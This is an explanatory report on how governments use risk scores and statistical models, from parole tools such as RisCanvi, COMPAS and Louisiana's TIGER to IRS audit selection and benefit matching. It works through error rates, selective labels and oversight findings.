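# Algorithmic decisions in government: parole scores, tax audit selection and benefit claims

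## What a government risk score is and how it enters a decision

A government risk score is a number or category, calculated by a formula, that estimates how likely some outcome is for a person or case. Parole boards use these scores when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Tax authorities use them to choose which returns to audit, and benefit agencies use them to decide whether to pay a claim or investigate it. The formula may be a one-page list of points that a clerk could add up, or software developed using millions of old records.

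In all three settings, an official has to act without knowing a key fact: whether a prisoner will commit another crime, whether a tax return omits income, or whether a claimant has unreported earnings. Investigating everyone closely would cost too much. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 0.54% of individual returns, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which draws on about 148 million returns. The state's guess can also have serious consequences. A parole board can keep someone in prison for years longer, and a tax audit typically freezes a low earner's refund until it ends.

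### From parole tables to computer matching

Government risk scores are nearly a century old. In 1926 inmates escaping from an Illinois prison murdered a deputy warden, and police searching the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission, and for its 1928 report the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess built a points table to predict who would break parole. Burgess considered "mental age", nationality and social types such as the hobo and the ne'er-do-well. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the table's categories to the belief that a class of people born inferior commits most crime. Illinois began using the table in 1933 and was the only state with such a tool until the 1960s.

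Tax scoring began with computers. In 1960, IRS staff still selected returns for audit by hand, and they did so inconsistently and without getting through them all. According to Hiniker's *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, an account from inside the agency, the IRS then programmed its examiners' rules of thumb into a computer, which selected far more returns than anyone could audit. A statistical score called DIF (discriminant function) replaced those rules. *IRS' Return Selection Process* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog, dates the score's first use to 1969, while Hiniker dates its full use to 1971.

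Welfare agencies took up data matching, comparing records held by different agencies to find inconsistencies. A few states were checking welfare rolls against wage records in the early 1970s, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research arm of Congress. In November 1977 the federal government announced Project Match, which compared welfare rolls with the federal payroll, and in 1979 Congress required states to use wage matching for the main family benefit. Agencies throughout the federal executive branch now use matching, and the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* notes that some programmes compare millions of records.

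### Rules, points tables and models

A fixed rule calculates an entitlement or a debt from facts on file, without predicting anything. The IRS corrects some returns this way without an audit, for instance when the arithmetic is wrong or when the claimant's age or reported income rules out a benefit. Data matching also uses a fixed rule, which flags any name that appears on both of the lists being compared. A fixed rule can do great harm if the facts or the rule are wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme did such harm without a predictive model, by raising welfare debts from averaged annual income.

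An actuarial points table predicts outcomes from past records. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how Burgess built one for parole. He took the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons and sorted them by 21 items, such as type of offence and number of associates. For each category within an item, he worked out how many men had violated parole. A man earned one point for each category he belonged to that had a below-average violation rate, so a high total meant good prospects. Burgess then grouped the men by total and counted the violations in each group. Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with two to four points.

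To build a machine-learning model, a computer searches for the weights or branching rules that best fit past cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compared three formulas on the same 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019. RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia has used since 2009, is a fairly simple statistical formula with 43 inputs. The other two were a points table with whole-number weights chosen by an optimisation program, and a model that adds up many small decision trees. The tree model and the points table were about equally accurate, correctly classifying 70.7% and 70.0% of people respectively when reoffenders and non-reoffenders are given equal weight as groups.

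Points tables and learned models overlap. A computer fitted the weights in DIF, but the IRS stored the result as look-up tables that assigned points to each range of amounts on a line of the return, and the points were added to give a total.

### The errors in a score

Suppose a formula puts each of 1,000 prisoners in a high, medium or low risk band before a parole board releases them. The board follows them for some years and finds that 300 reoffend. The numbers below are invented.

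| Score band | Prisoners | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Medium | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| High and medium together (flagged) | 350 | 180 | 170 | 51% |
| Low (not flagged) | 650 | 120 | 530 | 18% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Reoffending is the target outcome, meaning what the formula predicts, and someone has to choose how to define it. RisCanvi's target is a return to prison on a new sentence within five years. Other tools use re-arrest. Singh and Castillo object to this because an arrest is not a conviction and police arrest some groups more than others. Tax agencies have just as much choice, since they can pursue all unpaid tax or only some kinds of it.

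The base rate is the share of a group in which the target outcome occurs, here 30%. The cutoff is the score above which the agency treats a case differently. With the cutoff between low and medium, the board flags 350 people, and three error measures follow, each with its own denominator:

- Precision is the share of flagged people who did reoffend: 180 of 350, or 51%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flagged anyway: 170 of 700, or 24%.
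- The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score missed: 120 of 300, or 40%.

So the same tool wrongly flags about a quarter of harmless people, and about half the people it flags are harmless. Overall accuracy is the least useful figure. This score classifies 710 people correctly, or 71%, but a clerk who predicted that nobody would reoffend would get 700 right. Similarly, in Catalonia, RisCanvi correctly classified 71.5% of the people released in 2019. Since 29% of them went back to prison, predicting that nobody would return would have been right for 71%. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who did return.

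Moving the cutoff reduces one type of error and increases the other. If the board flags only the high band, precision rises to 60% and the false positive rate drops to 9%, but the score misses 210 of the 300 reoffenders, or 70%. Choosing between cutoffs is a value judgment about how many people the state is willing to hold unnecessarily for each crime it prevents.

AUC grades a score without requiring a cutoff. It is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table has 300 × 700 = 210,000 such pairs. The reoffender is in the higher band in 105,300 of them and in the same band in 78,900. Counting each tie as half gives (105,300 + 39,450) / 210,000, or about 0.69. The same calculation on Burgess's published percentages gives roughly 0.79, which overstates the accuracy of his method because he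 tested the points on the same men he had derived them from. Schuessler reports that when a researcher named Sanders built a similar table from 5,683 federal prisoners and tried it on people released in the following six months, the steady progression of violation rates became erratic.

A risk score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. For example, a medium-risk band might contain 120 people under thirty and 80 older people. If 54 of the younger people and 36 of the older people reoffend, the rate is 45% in both groups, so "medium" means the same for each. If the counts are 66 and 24, the band still averages 45%, but that understates the risk for the younger group (55%) and overstates it for the older group (30%). Calibration can also fail over time. Parolees released in Illinois in 1939 and 1940 violated parole less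 often, at every score, than the state's 1938 table had projected.

The same arithmetic works for a match between two lists. Time reported that in a Project Match pilot covering 6,000 federal employees, 216 names appeared on both lists. Of those people, 77 were ineligible for welfare and 39 more were getting too much, so precision was at least 54%. Massachusetts did much worse in 1982 when it compared welfare rolls with bank records. About 160 people received notices ending their benefits, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that more than 110 of the notices were based on wrong information, such as an inaccurate social security number or burial money held in trust. Precision was below a third, largely because of faults in the records.

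Even a well-calibrated score describes a group. Experts told ProPublica that a parole tool can predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend without showing which 40. Tax audit scores have a similar limit. In *Resource Requirements and Allocations in IRS' Audit Division*, Hoffman, Joel and Pearl (1979) took a random sample of returns filed in 1970 and ranked them within each class of taxpayer, once by DIF score and once by how much an audit changed the tax bill. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.19 to 0.55 for individual returns. When they averaged the returns in batches of about 4% of a class, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. A high score was therefore good evidence about a batch but rather weak evidence about a single return.

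### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table assumes that the board released all 1,000 people and could see who reoffended, but real agencies don't have outcomes for everyone. If the board had kept the 350 flagged prisoners inside, it would have seen 120 reoffences among the 650 it released, but it would not know how many of the 350 would have reoffended. That number could be anywhere from zero to 350, so the base rate for the whole 1,000 could be anywhere from 12% to 47%, and the precision of the score anywhere from zero to 100%.

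This gap in the data is called the selective labels problem. It arises because agencies see outcomes only for the people they released, audited or investigated. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime in the community, the events that bail tools are meant to predict. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed cases may be too high where accuracy matters most, for instance if the people whom judges refused bail would not have reoffended. It proposes judging a model against every pattern of missing outcomes that the data allow. The range from 12% to 47% is a simple example of this approach.

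Tax agencies have the same problem, since they find unreported income only on the returns they audit. If an agency mostly audits one kind of claim, most of the errors it records will be in that kind of claim, and a model fitted to those records will tend to select more of the same claims for audit. Elzayn and colleagues avoided this problem by using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns. A parole board has no comparable solution, because it can hardly release prisoners at random to see what they do.

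### Four ways to use a score

A score can inform an official's decision. In Catalonia, prison social workers, psychologists and lawyers use the RisCanvi band in their evaluations, which courts consider when a prisoner asks for parole. The official may override the score, or depart from what it recommends, and so remains answerable for the result. But the official may be unable to explain the score. Singh and Castillo point out that neither prisoners nor the staff who assess them can typically see the scoring rule, which makes the score hard to contest.

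The IRS uses a computer score called DIF to rank every individual tax return, and returns that score above a national cutoff go into a pool. District offices request as many as they can handle and receive the highest-scoring ones first. According to GAO, experienced examiners then either accept a return as filed or send it on for audit. A return's rank matters more to the taxpayer than the score itself, and the number of examiners largely determines how far down the ranking the agency gets. The IRS keeps the selection details confidential so that people cannot adjust their returns to avoid being selected.

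A score can also bar a case from being heard, as Louisiana's TIGER score has done since 2024 for prisoners it does not rate low risk. No official with the power to override the score ever takes up these cases, so whoever set the cutoff has decided them in advance.

Lastly, a formula can decide a case outright. Fixed rules do this most often, as when the IRS corrects a return automatically. A human may look at the file only after the taxpayer or claimant objects, so that person has to spot any mistake. The effect of an error therefore depends on how the score is used. With the same formula and error rates, the 170 people counted as false positives in the table would face a more sceptical hearing if the score informed the board, but would get no hearing if it barred them.

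## How parole scores are built and what they decide

Designers build a parole score from the records of people who have left prison. They decide how long to follow those people and what counts as failure, then look for facts that correlate with failure. They give each fact a weight, add up the weights and choose the cutoffs.

### From old records to a total

A follow-up period shorter than RisCanvi's five years would miss late offences, although Singh and Castillo note that most people who reoffend do so within a year of release. A longer period makes the data more out of date. With five years, nobody released in 2019 could count as a success until 2024, by which time prisons and policing may have changed.

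Returns to prison are hard to count because courts are slow, and some people finish a sentence and then return to prison for a crime they committed before that sentence began. Catalan officials have to identify these cases by hand and do not do so regularly, so the formula in use is based on only about 1,000 releases.

RisCanvi's designers narrowed more than 100 candidate predictors to 43, using statistical tests and specialists' advice. Age is an obvious candidate because, among people who left Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, 50% of those under thirty reoffended, compared with 36% of those aged thirty or over.

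Burgess gave each of his items one point. RisCanvi gets its weights from logistic regression, which works with odds: the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If p is the probability of reoffending, the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Each x records one item about the prisoner, and each b is a weight that a computer fits to past cases. If age were the only item, the odds would be 0.50/0.50 = 1 for the younger group and 0.36/0.64 = 0.56 for the older one. The weight for being under thirty is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 1.78, which is about 0.58. Adding the other 42 items would change that weight, because young prisoners may also have more criminal friends, for example, and the regression splits the weight among correlated items. To make a table that a clerk can add up, a designer divides the weights by a convenient unit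 and rounds. With a unit of 0.3, being under thirty is worth two points.

Cutoffs then turn totals into bands. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool divides a scale of 0 to 18 points into low, typical and high bands. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to the tool, outside reviewers found the high-risk band inaccurate, and their recommendations included raising its cutoff and dropping the band altogether. An earlier version showed judges how a defendant's score compared with everyone else's. With a band alone, judges can't tell a defendant one point over the high-risk cutoff from one at the top of the scale.

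### One prisoner, six items

The US Parole Commission, which decided when to release federal prisoners, began using its Salient Factor Score in the 1970s. A high score favours the prisoner. The table below applies the 1998 version to an invented man who committed his offence at 24. He had two earlier convictions, one of which had sent him to jail for six months, and he had been out for a year and a half.

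| Item | Points available | This man | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | None 3; one 2; two or three 1; more 0 | Two | 1 |
| Earlier terms in custody of over 30 days | None 2; one or two 1; more 0 | One | 1 |
| Age at the offence, for people with up to three such terms | 26 or over 3; 22–25 2; 20–21 1; younger 0 | 24 | 2 |
| No such term, or at least three years since the last one | Yes 1; no 0 | 18 months | 0 |
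| On probation, on parole, in custody or an escapee at the time | No 1; yes 0 | No | 1 |
| Aged 41 or over at the offence | Yes 1; no 0 | No | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 10 | | 5 |

Five points put him in the "fair" band (4–5), one short of "good" (6–7). The commission then used a grid that combined his band with the seriousness of his offence. At the fourth of eight levels of seriousness, the usual time in prison was 26 to 34 months for a "fair" prisoner and 20 to 26 months for a "good" one. If he had been 26 at the time of the offence, with the same record, he would have scored one more point and received the shorter range.

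None of the items in this table could change after a prisoner entered prison. Commissioners considered his conduct there separately from the score. The ranges assumed good behaviour, and they could go above or below those ranges if they gave reasons.

### Why the mix of factors matters

Some factors in a parole score are fixed, such as age at first arrest, and others can change, such as the number of courses a prisoner has completed. Designers have good reason to favor fixed factors, which are usually already on file and hard to fake. But fixed factors can make it impossible for a prisoner to be rated low risk, depending on how many points they add and where the cutoff is. Suppose low risk means six points or fewer, and a prisoner has eight points from fixed factors and three from changeable ones. Even if he works off all three, he will still be two points over the cutoff.

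The federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to predict re-arrest or return to custody within three years. The items it scores include age and criminal history, as well as rule-breaking in prison and programmes completed. Prisoners earn time credits through courses and work, and generally need a minimum or low PATTERN risk level to use them for an earlier move to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release. PATTERN does not govern parole, which Congress abolished for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onwards.

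RisCanvi has 20 fixed items and 23 changeable ones. The fixed items include past disciplinary files and problems in employment. A prisoner can do little about some of the changeable ones, including lack of money, the distance between home and prison, and family burdens. Progress on others, such as education, drug dependence and response to treatment, can lower the score, but Singh and Castillo warn that this is not guaranteed. In their own models, they forbade negative weights so that removing a problem could never raise a prisoner's total.

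Prisons also have to reassess the items that can change. Catalan prisons are supposed to reassess every prisoner every six months, but most prisoners wait longer, and complete assessments can be relied on only near the end of a sentence. Someone who finishes a course in the third year may therefore wait a long time before the score reflects it.

Removing the score would not necessarily help. Crowe (2026), in *Study finds static case factors outweigh persons’ transformation*, reports on a study of parole in California and 34 other states by the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group. The study found that at parole hearings, criminal history and the nature of the crime often outweigh a prisoner's progress. A board can weigh the past as heavily as any formula does, though it can also change its mind about a particular person.

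### Scores as advice: Catalonia and New York

Catalonia introduced RisCanvi to assess the risk of violence. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, lists four outcomes the tool covers: self-harm or suicide, violence against inmates or staff, escape or failure to return from leave, and violent crime. The tool's stated aim was better treatment for prisoners, and prison staff still use it to plan rehabilitation and to advise judges on parole. A justice department official confirmed in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that nobody outside the department had reviewed the tool in its first eleven years, and the department had no figures on how it performed for women or foreigners. Several outside examinations have followed, including Singh and Castillo's re-analysis.

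When staff override a RisCanvi rating, the original score stays on record. Singh and Castillo cite a 2026 report in the newspaper *Público* of several cases in which staff lowered a prisoner's high-risk rating and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then used the original score to oppose parole. This account is second-hand and doesn't give the number of cases. If it is right, an override doesn't stop later officials from using the original score against a prisoner, and the professionals who met the prisoner have to defend their judgment against a formula that none of them can inspect.

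New York's parole board uses COMPAS, a commercial tool best known for a dispute over whether it treats Black defendants fairly. An assessor fills in a questionnaire from records and an interview, and the software returns ratings on several scales, such as the risk of violence. Prison Legal News, a magazine on prisoners' rights, describes COMPAS as generally used alongside ordinary parole hearings and interviews. New York uses it this way, and the board also weighs the crime, the prison record and plans for release. Under board rules adopted in 2017, commissioners who refuse release against a COMPAS rating must name the scale they are departing from and give a reason specific to that prisoner. A favourable score can therefore make a refusal harder to justify.

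An error in a parole score's inputs can do damage that is hard to trace. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar, reported in 2017 on Glenn Rodríguez, whom the New York parole board had turned down despite a strong record of rehabilitation. His COMPAS form contained a wrong answer about his conduct in prison. Rodríguez could point to the mistake, but he could not show how much it had raised his score because the company keeps the weights secret. The same secrecy was an issue in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case. Even experts get only restricted access. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how COMPAS's owners imposed strict confidentiality terms on an expert witness in *Flores v. Stanford*, a federal lawsuit over New York parole denials.

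### Louisiana's TIGER

TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry, began as a way to assign treatment to prisoners. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 initiative to reduce prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that the plan was to give prisoners with high scores, those rated most likely to reoffend, a lot of counselling, therapy and job training.

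ProPublica's list of the score's factors includes the crimes committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. The score doesn't account for anything a prisoner has done in prison to change. This omission does little harm when the score is used to identify who needs treatment, but it matters a great deal when the same score is used years later to determine who can apply for parole.

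The parole board started consulting TIGER in 2018. Some members turned down everyone rated moderate or high, while others, such as the former judge Tony Marabella, cared more about discipline and completed programmes. The law allowed both approaches. A low-risk rating was one of the conditions for parole by a majority vote, but a unanimous panel could release someone with a worse rating. Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) removed that exception, and since 1 August 2024 parole has required both a unanimous vote and a low-risk rating.

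Two men with the same moderate rating were treated differently before and after the change. Alonzo Allen, serving 40 years for drug and gun offences, went before the parole board in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the panel voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck and had kept to his parole terms. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year drug sentence when officials cancelled his hearing two months before it was due. An old parole violation, for drinking and breaking curfew, had worsened his score. Allen's success alone cannot show that moderate ratings are generally wrong, but his case does show that a hearing can bring out evidence such as a warden's account of a prisoner's progress.

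The law restricts when the board may grant parole but does not forbid hearings. Officials cancel hearings that could not end in release. The amended statute, Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, does not name TIGER or define "low risk". It lets the corrections secretary, who heads the prison system, choose the "validated" instrument, which gives the secretary considerable influence over who can be paroled. The board must still consider each prisoner's conduct and attitude in prison, but for someone with a moderate rating, that can no longer lead to release.

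When ProPublica reported on the law, about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some of them were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven national experts told its reporters that no other state used scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population. In Hawaii, by contrast, prisoners with a low score must be paroled unless there is good cause to refuse.

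Paroles in Louisiana fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. WRKF (2026), a public radio station in Baton Rouge, later counted 185 paroles under Governor Jeff Landry, against 858 in the two years before he took office, a drop of 78%. TIGER cannot explain the whole drop. The law also requires 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, up from 12 under the old majority-vote rule, and makes some prisoners wait longer before they can try again (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)*, 2024). Landry had also appointed five new members to the seven-member board.

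The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk ratings between 1 August and 13 December 2024, or about 16 a month. If every one of those hearings would have ended in parole, the score would account for roughly 16 of the 26 fewer paroles a month. The true share could be lower, since boards refuse many people, or higher, since the count leaves out hearings that officials never scheduled.

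Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, defended it on grounds of efficiency, arguing that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. The board's reports show that it heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That makes a surge in petitions hard to believe, although the number of hearings doesn't show how many petitions were waiting. A board short of time could also have used the score to decide whom to hear first, without refusing to hear the rest.

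The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said the reforms would improve public safety. In the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), she gives a five-year return-to-custody rate of about 23% for people the board had released, and credits careful, individual review. But people followed for a full five years were released before the 2024 law, when the board could still parole someone with a moderate rating. The rate is therefore better evidence for the old system than for the new one, and it is limited evidence even for the old system because the board had picked the people it thought safest.

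The bar has a lasting effect only on prisoners serving sentences from before August 2024, because Louisiana has abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after that date. The main legal objection is therefore that it may violate the US Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence, so tying it to a score that a prisoner cannot lower appears to increase the punishment. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections' *What is Parole?* describes parole as a discretionary decision with no right of appeal, so the state could argue that a prisoner who was never entitled to release has lost nothing he was owed. The dispute is over whether losing the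 chance to be considered for parole counts as extra punishment when release was never certain.

No lawsuit over TIGER appears to have been reported by late 2026. The legislature amended the parole statute twice in 2025 and kept the low-risk condition. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, cite a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a nonpartisan research organisation, that the wider rollback of parole will double the state's prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion for new prisons. That forecast includes the abolition of parole for new crimes, so the score would account for only part of the increase.

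## How tax authorities choose returns to audit

Unlike a parole board, which rules on the people who come before it, a tax authority has to find its cases among millions of returns. The IRS estimates that Americans fell $688 billion short of the tax they owed for 2021, and that $542 billion of this came from returns that understated the tax. These estimates appear in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

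The IRS judges how well it chooses returns to audit partly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without changing the tax due. This rate and precision add up to roughly 100%, so a no-change rate of 40% means a precision of about 60%. A high no-change rate means examiners are wasting time and putting honest people through an audit.

### Random audits

To learn how common misreporting is, the IRS runs the National Research Program, which audits a sample of returns chosen by lot.

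Returns can have different chances of selection. Suppose the IRS audits one in 100 high earners and one in 10,000 other people. Each audited high earner represents 100 returns, and each other audited person represents 10,000. Totals weighted this way describe the whole population as long as every return has some chance of selection and the IRS knows that chance.

In the 2019 filing season, the IRS began using machine learning to choose part of this sample. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, it picked 4,000 returns with the new method and 4,000 with the old one. The next year it used only the new method, for about 1,500 returns. GAO found that the IRS had not finished documenting which variables the models used or who was responsible for each step, and the IRS then updated its documents. Such records matter more for a research sample than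 for most audits, because later analysts cannot weight the sample properly without knowing how it was chosen.

Random audits also miss whatever an examiner fails to find. TIGTA notes that the $688 billion estimate does not fully cover foreign income, digital assets or income passed through partnerships, because data are lacking. A score fitted to these audits will be weakest on the same kinds of income.

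### How a discriminant function ranks returns

The IRS uses the research audits to build DIF, the score that ranks ordinary returns. DIF is a discriminant function, a weighted sum of a return's features. The IRS chooses the weights that best separate returns on which an audit found a substantial error from returns on which it did not.

The following example is invented and uses only two features of a small trader's return: business expenses as a percentage of takings, and gifts to charity as a percentage of income. In the research audits, returns with substantial errors average 70% for expenses and 6% for gifts, while the other returns average 50% and 4%. Within each group, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns spread around the average, is 20 points for expenses and 2 points for gifts. If the two features are otherwise unrelated, each weight is the gap between the group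 averages divided by the square of the standard deviation:

- Expenses: (70 − 50) / 20² = 0.05
- Gifts: (6 − 4) / 2² = 0.5

The score is 0.05 × expenses + 0.5 × gifts. A point of gifts counts ten times as much as a point of expenses because gifts vary so little between returns that a small difference is informative. With more features, some of them correlated, a computer does the equivalent calculation with matrices.

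| Return | Expenses | Gifts | Score | Chance of a substantial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 3% | 5.5 | 20% |
| B | 50% | 8% | 6.5 | 40% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 4.5 | 8% |

The last column assumes that 20% of all such returns contain a substantial error and that both features follow a bell curve in each group. A score of 5.5 lies halfway between the two group averages and is equally common in both, so it leaves the chance of a substantial error at 20%. Each point above that multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Return B ranks first, ahead of A with its much larger expenses, because it resembles the problem returns more closely than the others do. Nobody has yet found anything wrong with B, and it is still more likely than not to be free of substantial error.

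### Why the formula is secret

The real DIF formula is secret. US law allows the IRS to withhold its standards for selecting returns if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. TIGTA blacked out about ten lines of its review just after explaining that DIF depends on the research audits.

In the invented example, a cheat who knew the weights would claim false expenses instead of false gifts, since ten false points of expenses add no more to the score than one false point of gifts. The IRS is worried that the score would then lose its value and have to be replaced, which would mean paying for new research audits.

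Secrecy also prevents honest taxpayers from finding out why the IRS chose their returns, or whether the formula treats some kinds of people unfairly. The harm is smaller than with a secret parole score, because the audit itself tests the suspicion and a taxpayer with good records can disprove it without seeing the formula. Taxpayers who can't produce the records or don't answer the audit letter have much less protection.

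### From examiners to anomaly models

Examiners used to read high-scoring individual returns, a step the IRS calls classification, but a model now does this. IRS staff began developing it in 2017. It uses nearly all the individual returns for a given year to learn how the lines usually relate to each other, and it recommends up to three issues for audit. The examiner and a manager can add or drop issues. IRS managers told TIGTA that the change freed 14 staff to carry out audits, and that they expected those audits to add about $26 million a year in tax assessments. Because that estimate measures the value of the examiners' time, it doesn't show that the model finds errors better than they did.

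DIF uses returns on which an examiner has established the right answer, whereas the classification model is unsupervised, meaning that a computer searches for patterns in the returns without labels showing which ones were wrong. If most traders with small sales claim little for travel, a large travel claim will stand out. It may be false, or the trader may have had an unusual year.

The IRS has built similar models for companies with $10 million to $250 million in assets and for large partnerships. TIGTA could not judge how well either performed. The IRS had no separate figures on audits that came from the company model, and audits from the partnership model had not finished.

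A fourth model, for choosing which individual returns to audit, did produce results in a pilot. It raised more tax per hour of audit work, but a larger share of its audits ended with no change to the tax owed. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 audits find $2,000 each, raising $120,000. If 40 of 100 find $5,000 each instead, they raise $200,000, but 20 more people are audited without owing any more tax. Better statistics can't determine which result is preferable. When TIGTA reported, the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

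### Audits of tax credits by post

The IRS has a separate, largely automated system for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The amount of the credit depends on earnings and the number of qualifying children, and a child must generally live with the claimant for more than half the year. Many disputes are therefore about where a child lived, which cannot be proved from a tax form.

A program called the Dependent Database compares each claim with other records, such as birth and custody records, and applies a set of rules. A claim might break a rule if a custody record places the child with another parent. The program also scores the claims, and the IRS selects from those that look most doubtful. Software then mails a letter asking for proof, such as school or medical records that show the child's address. If nobody replies, the software can move the case to a denial with little or no involvement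 from an examiner.

Audits by post cost the IRS far less than sending an examiner to go through a business's books, which helps explain why it does so many of them. But they shift much of the work to the claimant, who may have moved house, may not understand the letter or may struggle to get a document from a landlord. The IRS denies the claim if the letter goes unanswered, just as it does if the claim is false. So even if few of these audits leave the return unchanged, that is weak evidence that the IRS chose the right people.

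### Feeding results back into the models

TIGTA's main recommendation was that the IRS use the results of finished audits to monitor and improve its newer models. If an issue that the classification model recommends rarely leads to a change in tax, the IRS could remove it from the model's recommendations. If examiners keep adding an issue that the model missed and finding errors, the IRS could add it to the model.

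TIGTA also recommended combining several models where appropriate, and measuring performance after a model goes into use. The IRS had tested its models in pilots and on past cases before introducing them, but had no adequate way to show that they then outperformed the methods they replaced. The IRS agreed to all three recommendations. It said that it already combined models and that the other two depended on staffing and new Treasury guidance. In January 2026 the federal oversight website still listed all three as open.

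Feedback of this kind takes time. For 2021 returns, the first audits could begin in October 2022, and the classification model ran for the last time in February 2023, when few audits had finished. Audits of the mid-sized companies take more than a year on average.

Selective labels also limit what a model can learn from finished audits. An opinion column, Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights*, objected that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at higher rates than others, and that a model carelessly trained on those audits could carry the bias forward. The danger would be greater in EITC selection, which TIGTA's review did not cover, because a model trained on past denials could learn to pick people who don't answer letters. The objection is a good reason to check any retrained model against the research audits and to record unanswered letters separately from proven errors. It does less to justify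 ignoring audit results altogether, because a model that never uses them can repeat the same mistake every year.

### The state of the IRS's models in 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, compared with 10 on the agency's first list in August 2022. Part of this rise comes from better record-keeping, since the IRS later added 43 uses that had begun before August 2022. The IRS was still developing 77 of the 126, or 61%. It could leave 65 out of its public inventory because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects.

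Of the 126 uses, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Most of them give a risk score or a recommendation, which an official reviews before deciding whether to open an audit or investigation.

The IRS was losing the people who build and check these systems. Its research division told GAO that 63 employees who worked on AI had left in the first five months of 2025. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff and stopped its quality reviews of inventory entries. The IRS also opened fewer audits, down from 335,000 in fiscal year 2024 to 205,000 in 2025, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, as cited in Money (2026). Officials warned GAO that fewer audits would mean less data for training models, or for retraining them when tax law changes. A shortage of examiners may therefore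 make the scores worse as the IRS relies on them more.

GAO found that 62 inventory entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and the list left out several purchased tools that help investigators build criminal cases. A single entry covered a model that the IRS had built to select returns for research audits, although two other divisions were now using it to select returns for ordinary audits. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS would weigh the risks of each use. The IRS disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument. Some unnecessary audits are to be expected in a research sample, which is meant for measurement, but in an ordinary programme they are errors that the model should have avoided.

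The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include making a plan to fill skills gaps and properly checking the inventory. GAO still listed all eight as open in April 2026.

By then the IRS (2026) had a new policy requiring a named official to approve each use of AI and accept its risks. For "high-impact" uses, a team from several divisions must review the safeguards before approval. Money reports that these uses include AI that influences whether someone is audited. Officials can ask for exemptions from particular safeguards. The inventory lists the approving official's name, which may help a watchdog find out who was responsible, but it doesn't give a taxpayer any way to question a score.

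In September 2026, practice was lagging behind the policy. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that TIGTA examined five AI uses and found no testing documents for four of them. IRS staff said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. The agency promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses already in operation as of November. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses by that time.

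### The Palantir pilot

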